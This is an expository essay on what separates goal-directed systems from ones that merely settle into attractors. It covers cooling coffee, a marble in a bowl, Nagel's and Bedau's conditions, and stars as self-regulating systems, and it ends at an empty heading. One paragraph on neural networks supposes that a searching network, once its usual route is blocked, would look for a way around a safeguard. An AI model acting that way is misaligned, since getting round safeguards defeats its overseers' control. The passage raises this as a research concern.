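# Physical Attractors and Goal Pursuit: What Separates Systems That Settle from Systems That Seek

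## Reliable end states and goals

Goal-directedness is the property of pursuing an outcome. A student walking to a lecture is goal-directed, and most writers on the subject would say the same of a bacterium swimming toward sugar and a torpedo homing in on a ship. Each reaches a particular end from many starting points and gets back on course after being knocked off it. Many physical processes do the same. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl settles at the bottom, a cloud of gas contracts into a star, and water in a freezer turns into ice crystals. Hardly anyone thinks the marble is trying to get to the bottom, but philosophers, biologists and engineers have disagreed since the 1940s about exactly what distinguishes it from the torpedo.

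### States, attractors and basins

The vocabulary for things that settle comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, in which a system's present condition determines, exactly or in probability, what happens next. A *state* is a complete description of such a system at one moment, and a *trajectory* is the series of states it passes through. The description is complete only relative to the quantities someone chose to include in the model. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (Bramson, 2008) defines a state as a value for every quantity in the model, so a difference in any one value makes a different state.

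Suppose a quantity x changes according to the rule dx/dt = −kx, where k is a positive constant and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The bigger x is, the faster it shrinks. A cooling cup of coffee follows this rule to a good approximation, with x as the number of degrees by which it is warmer than the room. The solution is x(t) = x(0)e^(−kt), where x(0) is the starting value. Setting e^(−kT) equal to 1/2 shows that x halves in a time T = (ln 2)/k, or about 0.69/k, whatever its starting value. If k is 0.1 per minute, a gap of 60 degrees shrinks to 30 in about seven minutes, and a gap of 6 degrees shrinks to 3 in the same time. Iced coffee has a negative x, and with the same k its gap from room temperature also halves about every seven minutes.

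Zero is the *attractor* here, a state that the system moves toward from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. (Strictly, x gets ever closer to zero without reaching it.) An attractor can also be a set of states, such as a cycle that the system repeats. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states that lead to it, which in this example is every number. The Santa Fe Institute's *basin of attraction* entry compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the lowest point. A *perturbation* is a disturbance that pushes the system off its course. If somebody tops up the cup and x jumps by five degrees, only half of that increase remains seven minutes later. If k were negative, zero would still be a state of rest, but any perturbation away from it would grow.

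The same shrinking happens to whole ranges of starting points. If cups start between 20 and 60 degrees above room temperature, the spread in their temperatures shrinks from 40 degrees to 20, then to 10, and soon nobody can tell from a cup's temperature how hot it was at the start. In mechanical systems this convergence depends on *dissipation*, the loss of energy from a motion, usually as heat through friction. MathWorld's *Attractor* entry states that volumes of states shrink exponentially in dissipative systems, while conservative systems, which lose no energy, have no attractors. After a push, for example, a frictionless pendulum keeps swinging to its new height forever.

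Mathematicians have never agreed on one definition of "attractor". In *On the Concept of Attractor*, Milnor (1985) reviewed several, most of which require some kind of stability, and proposed one that requires none. Under this definition, an attractor is roughly a closed set of states, none of them superfluous, that a randomly chosen starting point has some positive chance of approaching. In one of Milnor's examples, a point moves round a circle by the rule θ → θ + 1 − cos θ. It always moves forward, except at angle zero, where it stands still, and it approaches zero from every starting position. But if it is nudged slightly forward from zero, it travels round the entire circle before it comes back. Zero is therefore an attractor under Milnor's definition but not under the stricter ones. The stricter definitions are more helpful for a comparison with goals, because recovering readily from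 small disturbances is half of what makes an end state look like a goal.

Under the broad definitions, attractors are so common that having one can hardly be enough for having a goal. Under Milnor's definition, every smooth system whose states fill a closed and bounded space has at least one attractor, and Bramson proves the same for any system with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The attractor can be trivial. In a system that preserves volumes, for example, it can be the whole space, which attracts nothing from outside itself.

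### Plasticity and persistence

Philosophers of biology started instead with systems they were willing to call goal-directed and asked what those systems had in common. They settled on two signs. *Plasticity* is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. *Persistence* is compensating for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea 2020) illustrates both with a torpedo. The torpedo finds the target ship whether the crew launches it from the south or from the west, and if the noise of passing whales draws it off course, it turns back toward the ship once the whales have gone.

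Part of the appeal was that these signs can be observed. Explanation by ends, or teleology, has long been suspected of requiring a future outcome to cause present events. Intentions remove that worry, because the wish to catch a train exists before the run to the station. But Ernest Nagel, the American philosopher who did most to establish the two signs in the 1970s, wanted an account that also covered a tadpole turning into a frog, and a tadpole's tissues have no intentions. Nagel also rejected defining goal-directedness by an inner program, because people judge whether a process has a goal without ever seeing the program. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, objects that this confuses what makes something goal-directed with how anyone can tell that it is. The objection seems right, since people recognised gold by its colour long before anyone knew that its atomic number is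 what makes it gold.

The two signs remained in use after that argument. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) follows Nagel in treating them as the features that all goal-directed phenomena share, however different they are otherwise. It does not require goal-directed systems to have intentions.

Lee and McShea turned persistence and plasticity into measurements. Their persistence score is how much more likely than chance a thing is to move toward the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity was harder to measure, because on a line or a flat surface even a randomly wandering thing will eventually reach any given spot, provided nothing blocks or repels it. Reaching the goal from many starting points therefore proves little. Instead, they measure how much longer the path becomes as the starting point moves away from the goal, compared with the path of something that goes straight there.

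The cooling coffee gets full marks on both counts, because from every starting value x moves toward zero by the shortest path and never away from it. This doesn't refute Lee and McShea, who say that their scores cannot be used to decide whether a system is goal-directed and who apply them only to systems that people already agree about. But if the two signs were used as a definition, it would include things that hardly anyone would call goal-directed. Lee and McShea call this the problem of "overbreadth", and their example is a ball in a bowl. For systems that settle, one might call it the equilibrium problem, which is to find a condition that excludes marbles and cooling coffee but includes organisms and guided machines. The shape of the curve doesn't provide such a condition. If a well-insulated room has a heating and cooling unit that works in proportion to the gap between the actual temperature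 and a chosen one, that gap also obeys dx/dt = −kx, and Lee and McShea are willing to call a house with a thermostat goal-directed.

### The filings and Romeo

A much older contrast suggests what the coffee might be missing. In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James (1890) describes iron filings that fly to a magnet and stick to it. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card forever and never move around its edges. Romeo heads for Juliet in as straight a line as the filings when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he soon climbs it or finds another way around. James also compares air bubbles with a frog. Bubbles rising through a pail of water get stuck under an upturned jar, although a short trip back down to the rim would free them. A frog in the same spot also swims straight up, but when it meets the glass, it explores until it finds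 the rim.

James describes what Romeo and the frog show as "the fixed end, the varying means". The filings instead follow a fixed path, and whether it leads to the magnet depends on what lies in between. In the language of attractors, the card gives the filings a new resting place, where they settle as dependably as they would have on the magnet. The card is also a harder test than a small perturbation. A filing flicked slightly away from the magnet jumps back, just as x does, but to get round the card it would first have to move away from the magnet, and no force pushes it that way.

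This does not cleanly separate the living from the lifeless. Water running down a hillside gets around boulders on its way to the lake. Detours can also look more intelligent than they are. Okasha gives the example of *Portia*, hunting spiders that seem to study the ground and then take a roundabout route to their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments showed that the spiders choose their direction from moment to moment by a rule of thumb about whether they see horizontal lines, with no planning at all.

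James proposed the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means as a criterion of *mind*. Physiologists were already applying this test to frogs. A headless frog wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot, and if the experimenter amputates that foot, it often uses the left. Some physiologists inferred from this that the spinal cord acts with purpose. James cited them only to show that they were using this test, and did not say whether they were right. One can accept the test as a guide to goal pursuit without accepting that whatever passes it has a mind.

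### Four kinds of answer

There are roughly four views of the difference between the filings and Romeo. The first is that something in the system, such as the organisation of its parts or an inner representation of the end, really does separate systems that pursue outcomes from systems that merely end up in them. The second is that the difference is one of degree, with the marble near the bottom of the scale and Romeo high on it. The third places the line in the observer's description, so that someone who says "the torpedo is after the ship" is reporting which way of modelling the torpedo works. The fourth grants a goal to everything that converges, a conclusion the other three try to avoid.

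Most twentieth-century writers assumed that there is a real distinction between systems that pursue goals and systems that merely settle. Okasha thinks this needs a defence, and that the only promising one is to show that goal-directed processes share an inner state which represents the end and helps to bring it about. Otherwise, on Okasha's view, these processes are a varied group that we class together only because people tend to see purposes. *A Matter of Time* (2026) bases the distinction on self-preservation, defining a minimal biological goal as a bias toward compensating for disturbances in ways that keep the system going. The paper holds that a system that returns to an attractor that keeps it viable, but anticipates nothing, still falls short of agency in the strong sense. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026)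 also looks inside the system, arguing that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish agency from mimicry.

Lee and McShea favour treating goal pursuit as a matter of degree. So do Levin and Resnik (2026) in *Mind Everywhere*. They adopt James's idea of reaching one goal by different means, and hold that the lowest forms of goal pursuit need only persistence and plasticity. They count a home thermostat as an agent. But the coffee is again a problem, because it would rank above most students on a scale made of those two signs alone. Levin and Resnik also hold that a goal exists wherever the tools of control theory or behavioural science give good prediction and control of a system. This makes the goal depend partly on who is doing the predicting, and they accept that detecting agency depends on the observer.

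Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give the observer a much larger role. They point out that a rock can be seen as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They support this with a result from inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer from an agent's behaviour what reward it is maximising. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Behaviour alone therefore cannot determine the goal. Identifying one requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple rewards, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of that principle arbitrary.

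Okasha starts from nearly the same premise, that behaviour leaves the goal badly underdetermined, but draws the opposite conclusion, that researchers should study the mechanism instead. Much of the dispute is about whether this would help. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that it would not, at least for AI systems, because a researcher reading goals off a network's internal activity still has to tell one goal from a more finely specified version of it. This is a serious difficulty for identifying a system's specific goal, but it matters less for establishing whether the system represents any outcome at all, or searches for one.

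Few people defend the "everything" answer outright, but some hold related views. Tugby writes in *Teleology* that many scholars read Aristotle as holding that every causal power points toward its own exercise, and suggests that the water cycle might well be a goal-directed system. This stops short of the full claim, since a power can point toward an end without its owner being a goal-directed system. *What does it mean to be an agent?* describes goal-directed processes as those conducive to stable end states, with the end state as the goal. Taken alone, that description would give the coffee the goal of reaching room temperature, though the article goes on to discuss adaptive, autonomous systems. Others would deny goals even to some living things. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* treats talk of goals as useful shorthand and does not apply it to parts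 that can maintain themselves only inside a larger whole. Even if we granted goals to everything, we would still need another term for the difference between Romeo and the filings.

### Why it matters for neural networks

For trained neural networks, the choice among these answers has practical consequences. Developers train a network by gradient descent. They compute how its error on a set of examples would change with each of its adjustable numbers, the weights, and shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. The coffee equation is the simplest case. If the error is kx²/2, its slope is kx, and moving steadily against the slope gives dx/dt = −kx. Training is therefore a downhill process, and we can explain why the error falls without crediting the process with a goal. The network it produces, however, may either have habits that happen to end in certain outcomes,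 as the filings end at the magnet, or search among possible actions for those that bring an outcome about. The two kinds of network could behave alike until something blocks the usual route. The searching network would then look for a way around a safeguard that stops the habitual one. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models are dynamical systems and not optimizers until reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, and that developers have to train them to act as optimizers. One reason it gives is that systems which optimize a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small part (measure zero) of all possible dynamical systems. This is a good reason not to expect search by default, but a weaker reason to expect none after training, because developers do not pick networks at random, and they now routinely use reinforcement learning to reward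 models for reaching outcomes.

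## A marble in a bowl: returning to a state

A marble released on the side of a round bowl rolls down, overshoots the bottom, climbs partway up the other side and rocks back and forth until friction has taken its energy and it lies still at the bottom. If the bowl is part of a sphere of radius R, a marble a short distance r from the centre is on a slope of about r/R, so gravity pulls it back with a force of about r/R times its weight. In a bowl with a radius of 10 centimetres, that force is about a tenth of the marble's weight at 1 centimetre off centre and a fifth at 2 centimetres. The correction grows with the error, as it would in a well-designed controller, although no part of the bowl measures anything.

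Psych Web's *Equifinality* compares this marble to a furnace that heats a house to the thermostat setting whatever the weather. Both show what the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy called equifinality, which is much the same as plasticity. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, makes the comparison more exact by distinguishing deflecting forces, which push a system away from its "goal" state, from restoring forces, which bring it back. Behaviour is plastic if the restoring forces can vary in strength and direction, and persistent if, within limits, they eventually balance the deflecting forces.

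The marble passes both tests. Gravity drives it inward from every side, and it comes back after a flick. Its rocking is allowed because the definition requires only that a system oscillate around its goal or get ever closer to it. A hard enough flick will send the marble over the rim, but that doesn't disqualify it, since a torpedo also runs out of fuel and no animal can correct for every injury.

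### The blood and the bowl

Nagel's favourite example of a goal-directed system was the one that keeps the water content of mammals' blood near 90 percent. In Bedau's simplified version, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When an animal drinks or sweats, both rates change, and their combined effect brings the water content back toward 90 percent.

Nagel's account, which he called the system-property view, holds that a system is goal-directed because of the way its parts are organised, whether or not it has a mind or a designer. As Lee and McShea explain it, a homing torpedo qualifies because its parts respond to one another. When the target ship moves, its sound arrives from a new angle and sets off a series of coordinated changes inside the torpedo that turns the rudder, whereas a ball in a bowl has no parts that respond to one another in this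 way.

The trouble is that plasticity and persistence do not register this difference. Bedau calls anything that tends toward a steady state an equilibrium system, and the blood is one as much as the marble is, so an account of goals cannot simply exclude them all. To solve the equilibrium problem, which got its name from Bedau, it has to exclude the marble and keep the blood. (Bedau also counts the endless swing of a frictionless pendulum as an equilibrium that the system returns to. This is a mistake, since a push changes the height of such a swing for good, but a pendulum with friction makes the point well enough.)

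Nagel thought that if we counted the marble as goal-directed, the concept would apply to nearly every process and be useless. Bedau adds an objection based on breakdowns. Suppose a disease alters the kidneys so that they hold the blood at 85 percent as steadily as they once held it at 90. Judged by plasticity and persistence, 85 percent is now the goal, and the sick animal is pursuing it perfectly. Most people would say instead that the system is failing to reach 90. This objection threatens any account that infers a system's goal from its current behavior, including the one that counts marbles as goal-directed.

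Another reply is that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state, as we do with blood but not with marbles. Bedau has three objections. If goals depended on human interest, there would have been none before there were humans. There are also surely forms of life that nobody will ever discover, so nobody takes an interest in what they pursue. Finally, caring a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal.

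These objections work against the view that caring creates goals. They are much weaker against current observer-based views, which are about description and prediction. Someone can say that an undiscovered worm has goals because an observer *would* predict it well by attributing goals to it, even if nobody observes the worm or cares about worms. The objections also don't affect the argument against objective measurement in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

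Nagel had doubts of the same kind before settling on the system-property view. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes a passage from Nagel's 1961 book about how physicists before Newton explained falling and rising. They thought every kind of matter had a natural place, so they classified both a falling stone and rising smoke as goal-directed. Later physicists dropped that classification. Nagel concluded that it was an open question whether present classifications always have an objective basis either.

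### Six conditions

Still, Nagel and others thought that marbles and pendulums were too simple to have goals, and that a further condition would show this. Nagel took one from the theorist Gerd Sommerhoff, which requires the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be "orthogonal", or independent. Within limits, the value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. Independence is relative to the known laws of nature, so the discovery of a new law could in principle mean that a system no longer counts as having a goal. Suppes reports that Nagel accepted this as an honest admission about the state of science.

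Nagel did not make clear which variables must be independent. Bedau therefore considers several readings, along with a different condition from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, and labels the six conditions S1 to S6.

S1 requires only that at least two independent variables govern the system. This excludes an idealised marble and a simple pendulum, but not a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature. This "rubber pendulum" has two independent variables because the local temperature cannot be worked out from the force of gravity. A "balloon pendulum", which hangs beneath a balloon in the open air, also has two. When the air pressure changes, the balloon rises or sinks, which changes the pull of gravity on the bob. The change is only about 0.03 percent per kilometre of height, but S1 sets no minimum. Neither pendulum is any more goal-directed than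 one on a string, so S1 is too broad. It also includes most real pendulums, whose length, mass and air resistance all vary a little, and a marble in a bowl that is bobbing on a pond.

But temperature and air pressure do nothing to bring the bob back, so S2 requires at least two independent restoring forces. The kidneys and the muscles satisfy S2, but so does a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath it, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob toward its lowest point. S2 therefore still includes too much. Bedau does not raise this, but S2 also seems to exclude too much, since a torpedo that steers with a single rudder has only one way of correcting its course.

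S3 is meant to exclude the magnetic pendulum by requiring that the restoring forces be coordinated as well as independent. Gravity and magnetism are not coordinated, but neither are the kidneys and the muscles, since each responds directly only to the water in the blood. One could reply that the two organs affect each other through the blood, but gravity and magnetism affect each other just as indirectly, through the bob's position. S3 therefore excludes Nagel's own example. Bedau argues in another paper that some complicated equilibrium systems also satisfy S3. If so, it lets in systems it should exclude.

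S4 instead requires the deflecting forces to be independent of the restoring ones. In every pendulum so far, how far a push moves the bob determines how strongly it is pulled back, so S4 excludes them all. It also excludes almost everything that does have a goal, because persistence is a dependable match between disturbance and correction. If the amount of water the kidneys removed did not depend on how much the animal drank, the blood would not stay near 90 percent water for long.

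Nagel saw this difficulty, which the philosopher Andrew Woodfield had pressed, and revised the condition. Under S5, deflecting and restoring forces must be independent *apart from* any match that the system itself brings about. Nagel gave the example of a steam engine's governor. When it is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the governor's arms, because the connection ties one to the other and no law of nature does so by itself. But S5 is too broad, because the marble in the bowl also meets it. If someone smashes the bowl or slices off its sides, gravity acts on the marble as before, but the marble no longer returns after a push because the arrangement that turned gravity into a restoring force is gone.

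Van Gulick's condition, S6, says that the causal connection between deflecting and restoring variables must not be simple and direct. This seems to exclude the marble while still counting the kidneys, a guided missile and a woodpecker looking for grubs as goal-directed. Bedau offers an absurd machine as a counterexample. A steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon and swings above an electromagnet. This whole pendulum hangs from the bob of a second pendulum, inside a chamber without gravity. A waterfall far outside the chamber drives a generator that powers the magnet. The temperature in the chamber depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and the length of the rubber band depends on the temperature. The causal connection is complex and indirect, but the machine has no goal, so Bedau concludes that S6 is too broad.

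This is the least convincing of the six refutations. The traffic on the bridge changes the length of the rubber band, and the waterfall keeps the magnet running, but neither comes between a push on the bob and the bob's return. When somebody pushes the bob, the magnet pulls it back as directly as before. To make that connection indirect, one would have to add something like a camera that tracks the bob and a motor that moves it. Many people would then say that the machine is trying to keep the bob in place. Bedau says in a footnote that accounts based on internal mechanisms such as feedback face analogous problems, but the absurd pendulum does not show that they do.

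The argument also proceeds by small steps. Adding a magnet to a pendulum doesn't make it goal-directed, and neither does adding a balloon or a rubber band, so Bedau infers that no amount of added complexity will. Someone could argue in the same way that there are no heaps of sand, since one more grain never turns a few grains into a heap. People who think goal pursuit is a matter of degree will not accept the inference. But the examples do show that not just any kind of complexity is enough, which is a serious problem for the conditions that Nagel and Van Gulick proposed. Okasha similarly concludes that no version of the system-property view has managed to exclude the marble while also picking out a single goal for each process and allowing for goals that a system never reaches.

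### What the marble is good for

Bedau argues instead that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom is of no value to anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor on a steam engine is good for the people who use the engine. A marble rolling about in a bowl may happen to please someone, but it doesn't have to.

In Bedau's sense, X is good for Y if Y has interests of its own, those interests do not depend on the value a third party places on Y, and X promotes them or is part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even though the plant presumably has no attitude to water. A steady flow of water also keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. Bedau leaves it to a theory of value to explain why plants have interests and whirlpools do not.

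The diagnosis fits the case of the sick kidneys well. They hold the blood at 85 percent, but 90 percent is good for the animal, so they are failing by the standard of what is good for it.

Bedau's main test is to leave the marble and bowl unchanged and add a benefit. In one hypothetical case, a creature's organ of balance consists of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, and the creature keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. (Crayfish have something similar, grains of sand that rest on sensory hairs in a small sac.) In another, people put a marble in a bowl on a table to find out how steady the table is. Bedau says that in both cases the benefit gives the marble and bowl a function and makes them at least part of a goal-directed system, although the marble rolls just as it did before.

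An obvious objection is that the creature makes the difference, since it adds a lot of machinery as well as a benefit. Bedau replies that being part of something bigger and more complex isn't enough, because a solar system could contain a marble in a bowl without either of them having a goal. But the creature uses the marble's position to do something, and a solar system doesn't. If a magnet held the marble against one side of the organ, the marble would stay there and the creature would tilt its body to compensate, so the creature does all the correcting. A fairer comparison would keep the benefit but remove the use. Suppose a marble settles over a hole in the bottom of a bowl and happens to keep the rain off an insect living underneath. This is good for the insect, but the marble seems no more goal-directed than before.

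Bedau can accept that case, having proposed value as necessary but not sufficient. But the case weakens the test, because the balance organ no longer shows that value was what was missing. At most it shows that value is related to *function*, and functions differ from goals. Okasha remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what goal they have.

Goals that do harm make it easier to judge whether value is necessary. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) uses blood clotting as a main example of goal-directed activity. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, detect injury only indirectly, by responding to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that blood normally meets only when a vessel is damaged. This makes mistakes possible, and a clot that forms when it should not can block an artery. Such a clot is good for nobody,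 yet it results from the same goal-directed process as a clot that saves a life. Bedau could answer that clotting is valuable in general even if this clot is not. That seems a reasonable amendment, but it makes the condition depend on what behaviour of that kind usually does rather than on what a particular piece of behaviour does. Hill and colleagues make a similar move. They put correctness and error at the centre of goal-directedness, but measure correctness by whether an action is effective in its environment and say nothing about value judgments. They also point out that not every goal serves survival, since some animals sacrifice themselves, although one could reply that the sacrifice helps the colony survive.

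People are harder to fit into Bedau's account. Someone may walk through a storm to buy cigarettes while believing that smoking does more harm than good. Bedau allows that a goal-directed system need not actually provide value, as long as an appropriate person believed or intended that it would, but the smoker believes the opposite. The relief of the first cigarette may still be a benefit. But if getting what one is after always counts as a benefit, the condition follows trivially from the smoker's having a goal and can't explain why the smoker has one.

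Machines raise the problem more sharply. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses an example from Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics, of a weapon that turns out to be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intention. Its behaviour benefits nobody, yet the people running from it would be right to expect it to follow them around corners. Bedau might reply that the weapon has a goal because its designer intended it to be valuable in some way. But Tugby points out that a system could be goal-directed even if it came about by accident, provided it was organised in the right way. If lightning assembled an exact copy of the weapon on an uninhabited planet, Bedau would have to say that the copy pursues nothing, although it would chase a moving target exactly as the original does.

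Some readers will accept that. But then we could not use the difference between having a goal and lacking one to predict what a machine will do when something gets in its way, and such predictions are much of the reason for drawing the distinction. The diagnosis is more plausible for organisms, which may themselves benefit from their own behaviour.

### Convergence without value

If the missing ingredient is not value, it may be a better causal condition. The philosopher Michael Trestman, writing after Bedau, distinguishes explicit goal-directedness, in which a system represents its goal, from an implicit kind that depends only on causes. He analyses the implicit kind as "coherent dynamical convergence", where convergence amounts to plasticity and persistence. All of Bedau's pendulums converge in this way, so something other than convergence must rule them out as goal-directed.

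Trestman thinks the older requirement of orthogonality is enough to rule out the simple pendulum. On this reading, a goal-directed response must not be the inevitable effect of what provokes it, and we check this by looking for a contrast. A chicken pecks at a grain wherever the grain lies. We can imagine a fake chicken that ignores the grain, or a peculiar one that always pecks to the left of it, so the real chicken's accuracy was not inevitable. A pendulum's return is supposedly inevitable. But Bedau's smashed bowl provides the same kind of contrast, since the same marble, given the same push, does not return. If the contrast may involve a differently built chicken, it is hard to see why it may not involve a differently built bowl.

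Coherence probably doesn't exclude the pendulums either. If it requires all of a system's corrections to have a common explanation, a simple pendulum is fully coherent, because one force accounts for every return. If it requires separate mechanisms to work together, it excludes the magnetic pendulum but has the same problem that S3 had with the kidneys and the muscles. Trestman meant the new condition for harder cases than pendulums, and it may work better there. But it falls short as a solution to Bedau's problem because it leaves out the most obvious difference between the chicken and the bob. Light from the grain reaches the chicken's eyes, and what the eyes register directs its neck muscles, whereas the bob has only its own displacement, which produces the returning force directly.

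## A collapsing gas cloud: settling under gravity

A cloud of interstellar gas can't see either, but some clouds collapse into stars. A star corrects disturbances less directly than a pendulum bob does, through changes in its size, temperature and rate of nuclear reactions. This makes it a harder case than the marble for the view that complicated corrections give a system a goal.

### Gravity against pressure

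Stars form in molecular clouds, which are mostly cold hydrogen with some helium and dust. Gravity pulls the gas together, and pressure from the molecules' motion pushes it apart. Let K be the total kinetic energy of the molecules and U the cloud's gravitational energy, which is negative because pulling the gas apart takes work. According to the University of Oslo's *AST2000 Lecture Notes*, the cloud is in balance when 2K + U = 0, and it contracts when 2K is less than the size of U.

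For a uniform ball of gas with mass M, radius R and temperature T, K is 3Mk_BT/(2m) and U is −3GM²/(5R). Here m is the average mass of a gas particle, G is the gravitational constant and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperatures into energies. Doubling the mass at a fixed radius doubles K but quadruples U, so a heavy enough cloud will always contract. The threshold is the *Jeans mass*, named after the physicist James Jeans. In terms of the density ρ, it is

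M_J = (5k_BT/(Gm))^(3/2) × (3/(4πρ))^(1/2).

A cloud at 10 K with 10,000 molecules per cubic centimetre and an average particle 2.33 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom has a density of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ grams per cubic centimetre. Its Jeans mass is 5.4 times the mass of the Sun, in a ball about 0.85 light-years across.

That figure depends on a convention. *Physical Processes in Star Formation* (2020) starts from ripples in the gas instead. Short ripples travel as sound, while ripples longer than a certain wavelength grow. For the same cloud, a ball with a radius of half that wavelength contains 2.9 solar masses. The formula in *Toward Understanding Massive Star Formation* (2007) gives about 1.8 solar masses. *Physical Processes in Star Formation* notes that its choice is arbitrary within a factor of a few, so "roughly five solar masses" indicates only the scale of the threshold.

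Above the Jeans mass, contraction reinforces itself. If the radius of a ball of gas halves, the pressure needed to hold it up rises 16-fold, because that pressure varies as M²/R⁴. The gas becomes eight times denser, so if it stays at 10 K, its pressure rises only eightfold. This shortfall grows as the cloud shrinks, unlike the force on the marble, which pushes it back harder the further it moves from the bottom. A much lighter cloud, held in by the pressure of the gas around it, expands back after a slight squeeze. The Jeans mass is therefore something like the edge of a basin of attraction, with a diffuse cloud on one side and collapse on the other.

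Without pressure, a uniform ball of gas would fall to its centre in the *free-fall time*, √(3π/(32Gρ)), which is about 340,000 years for the example. As Case Western Reserve University's *Gravitational Collapse* explains, this time depends on the density and not on the radius, since gas farther out has farther to fall but more mass pulling it in. *BLAST* (2009), a survey of cold clumps of gas in the direction of the constellation Vela, found free-fall times of 340,000 years, give or take 120,000. But one of the clouds in the survey showed so little star formation that its clumps may well last much longer. The free-fall time is a minimum, and turbulence, magnetic fields and rotation can all delay a collapse.

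The gas stays cold at first because it radiates away the heat of compression. At around 10⁻¹³ grams per cubic centimetre, about 2.5 million times the density in the example, the dust becomes opaque and traps the heat. Halving the radius now raises the pressure by a factor of 18 to 32, depending on the type of gas. This is more than the factor of 16 needed to balance gravity, so the centre stops falling in and becomes a hot, slowly contracting ball.

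### Losing heat and getting hotter

The balance condition 2K + U = 0 is a form of the *virial theorem*, which applies to any body that is held together by its own gravity and close to equilibrium. Since U = −2K, the total energy E = K + U equals −K. When the body radiates, E falls, so K must rise, and the gas gets hotter as it loses energy. Half of the gravitational energy released by a slow contraction leaves as light, and the other half heats the gas.

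Physicists once suggested that contraction powered the Sun. According to the Oslo notes, it could have supplied about 1.1 × 10⁴¹ joules, enough for only about ten million years at the Sun's present brightness. Geologists have shown that the Earth is about 500 times older than that.

Lynden-Bell's *Negative Specific Heat in Astronomy, Physics and Chemistry* reports that astronomers have known since the late 1800s that a star expands and cools when it gains energy. Specialists in statistical mechanics were harder to convince, because a textbook proof seemed to show that adding heat always raises a body's temperature. The proof assumes that the body can reach a stable equilibrium with a large reservoir of heat, and a star can't. If it becomes slightly hotter than the reservoir, it loses heat, gets hotter still and loses more. Coffee approaches room temperature as it gives off heat, but the temperature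 of a body like this would move further from the room's, so k in the coffee equation would be negative.

### The stellar thermostat

Contraction heats the core of a young star until hydrogen begins to fuse into helium. As *Stellar models and stellar stability* explains, the same property that had driven the temperature up then keeps it steady. If the core briefly produces more energy than escapes from the surface, the star's total energy rises, so by the virial theorem it expands and cools. Fusion is slower in cooler, thinner gas, so production falls until it matches the escaping energy again. If the core produces too little energy, the star contracts and heats up, and fusion speeds up.

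The correction is strong because fusion is very sensitive to temperature. According to Troitsky (2026), in *Searches for new particle physics by methods of classical and neutrino astronomy*, the energy output of the reactions that provide over 99 percent of the Sun's energy varies as roughly the fourth power of the temperature, so a 1 percent rise in temperature increases their output by about 4 percent. In heavier stars, the output of the main reactions varies as the 17th to 20th power, so the same rise increases it by about 20 percent.

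This is negative feedback, because a change brings about its own reversal, but the star lacks the separate sensor and set point of an engineer's controller. The same gas that gets too hot also expands, and the core settles at whatever temperature makes the energy it produces equal to the energy that escapes. Troitsky considers what would happen if an unknown particle carried extra energy out of the Sun. The core would contract, heat up slightly and burn faster to cover the loss, but it would then stay at the higher temperature. Physicists can look for such particles because the shift would leave traces. The output of one kind of solar neutrino varies as the 20th to 25th power of the core temperature, so a core 1 percent hotter would emit at least 20 percent more of them.

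Van Gulick's condition requires an indirect connection between disturbance and correction, and the star is a better counterexample to it than Bedau's absurd pendulum. In the star, expansion, cooling and changes in nuclear reaction rates connect the two, and each step contributes to the correction, unlike the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge in Bedau's example. Yet few people would say that the Sun is trying to stay lit. Anyone who keeps the condition has to explain why those three steps count as a direct connection, or accept that the Sun has a goal.

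The thermostat works only because the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature. In stars lighter than about two solar masses, this stops being true in the core once its hydrogen has run out. The remaining helium becomes so dense that it is *degenerate*: its pressure comes mainly from a quantum-mechanical limit on how closely electrons can pack, and hardly depends on temperature. At about 100 million degrees the helium starts to fuse, at a rate that, according to Troitsky, is proportional to roughly the 40th power of the temperature. A 1 percent rise in temperature therefore increases the power by nearly 50 percent. The extra heat speeds up the nuclei but barely changes the pressure, so the core does not expand or cool, and fusion accelerates.

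This is the *helium flash*. According to *Asteroseismology of red giants & galactic archaeology* (2017), it lasts a few hours, and the layers around the core absorb the energy before any of it reaches the surface. The flash starts in a shell around the centre, because escaping neutrinos have cooled the centre, and models predict a series of smaller flashes after it. Once the core is hot enough to behave like an ordinary gas again, it expands and again regulates its temperature, now with helium as the fuel.

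During the flash, the same laws are acting on denser matter, so the core hasn't broken down or failed at anything. Diseased kidneys that hold an animal's blood at 85 percent water, by contrast, are failing to do something. This difference supports part of Bedau's diagnosis, that having a goal brings with it a standard by which a system can go wrong. It doesn't show that the standard has to come from what is good for something.

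### What collapse compensates for

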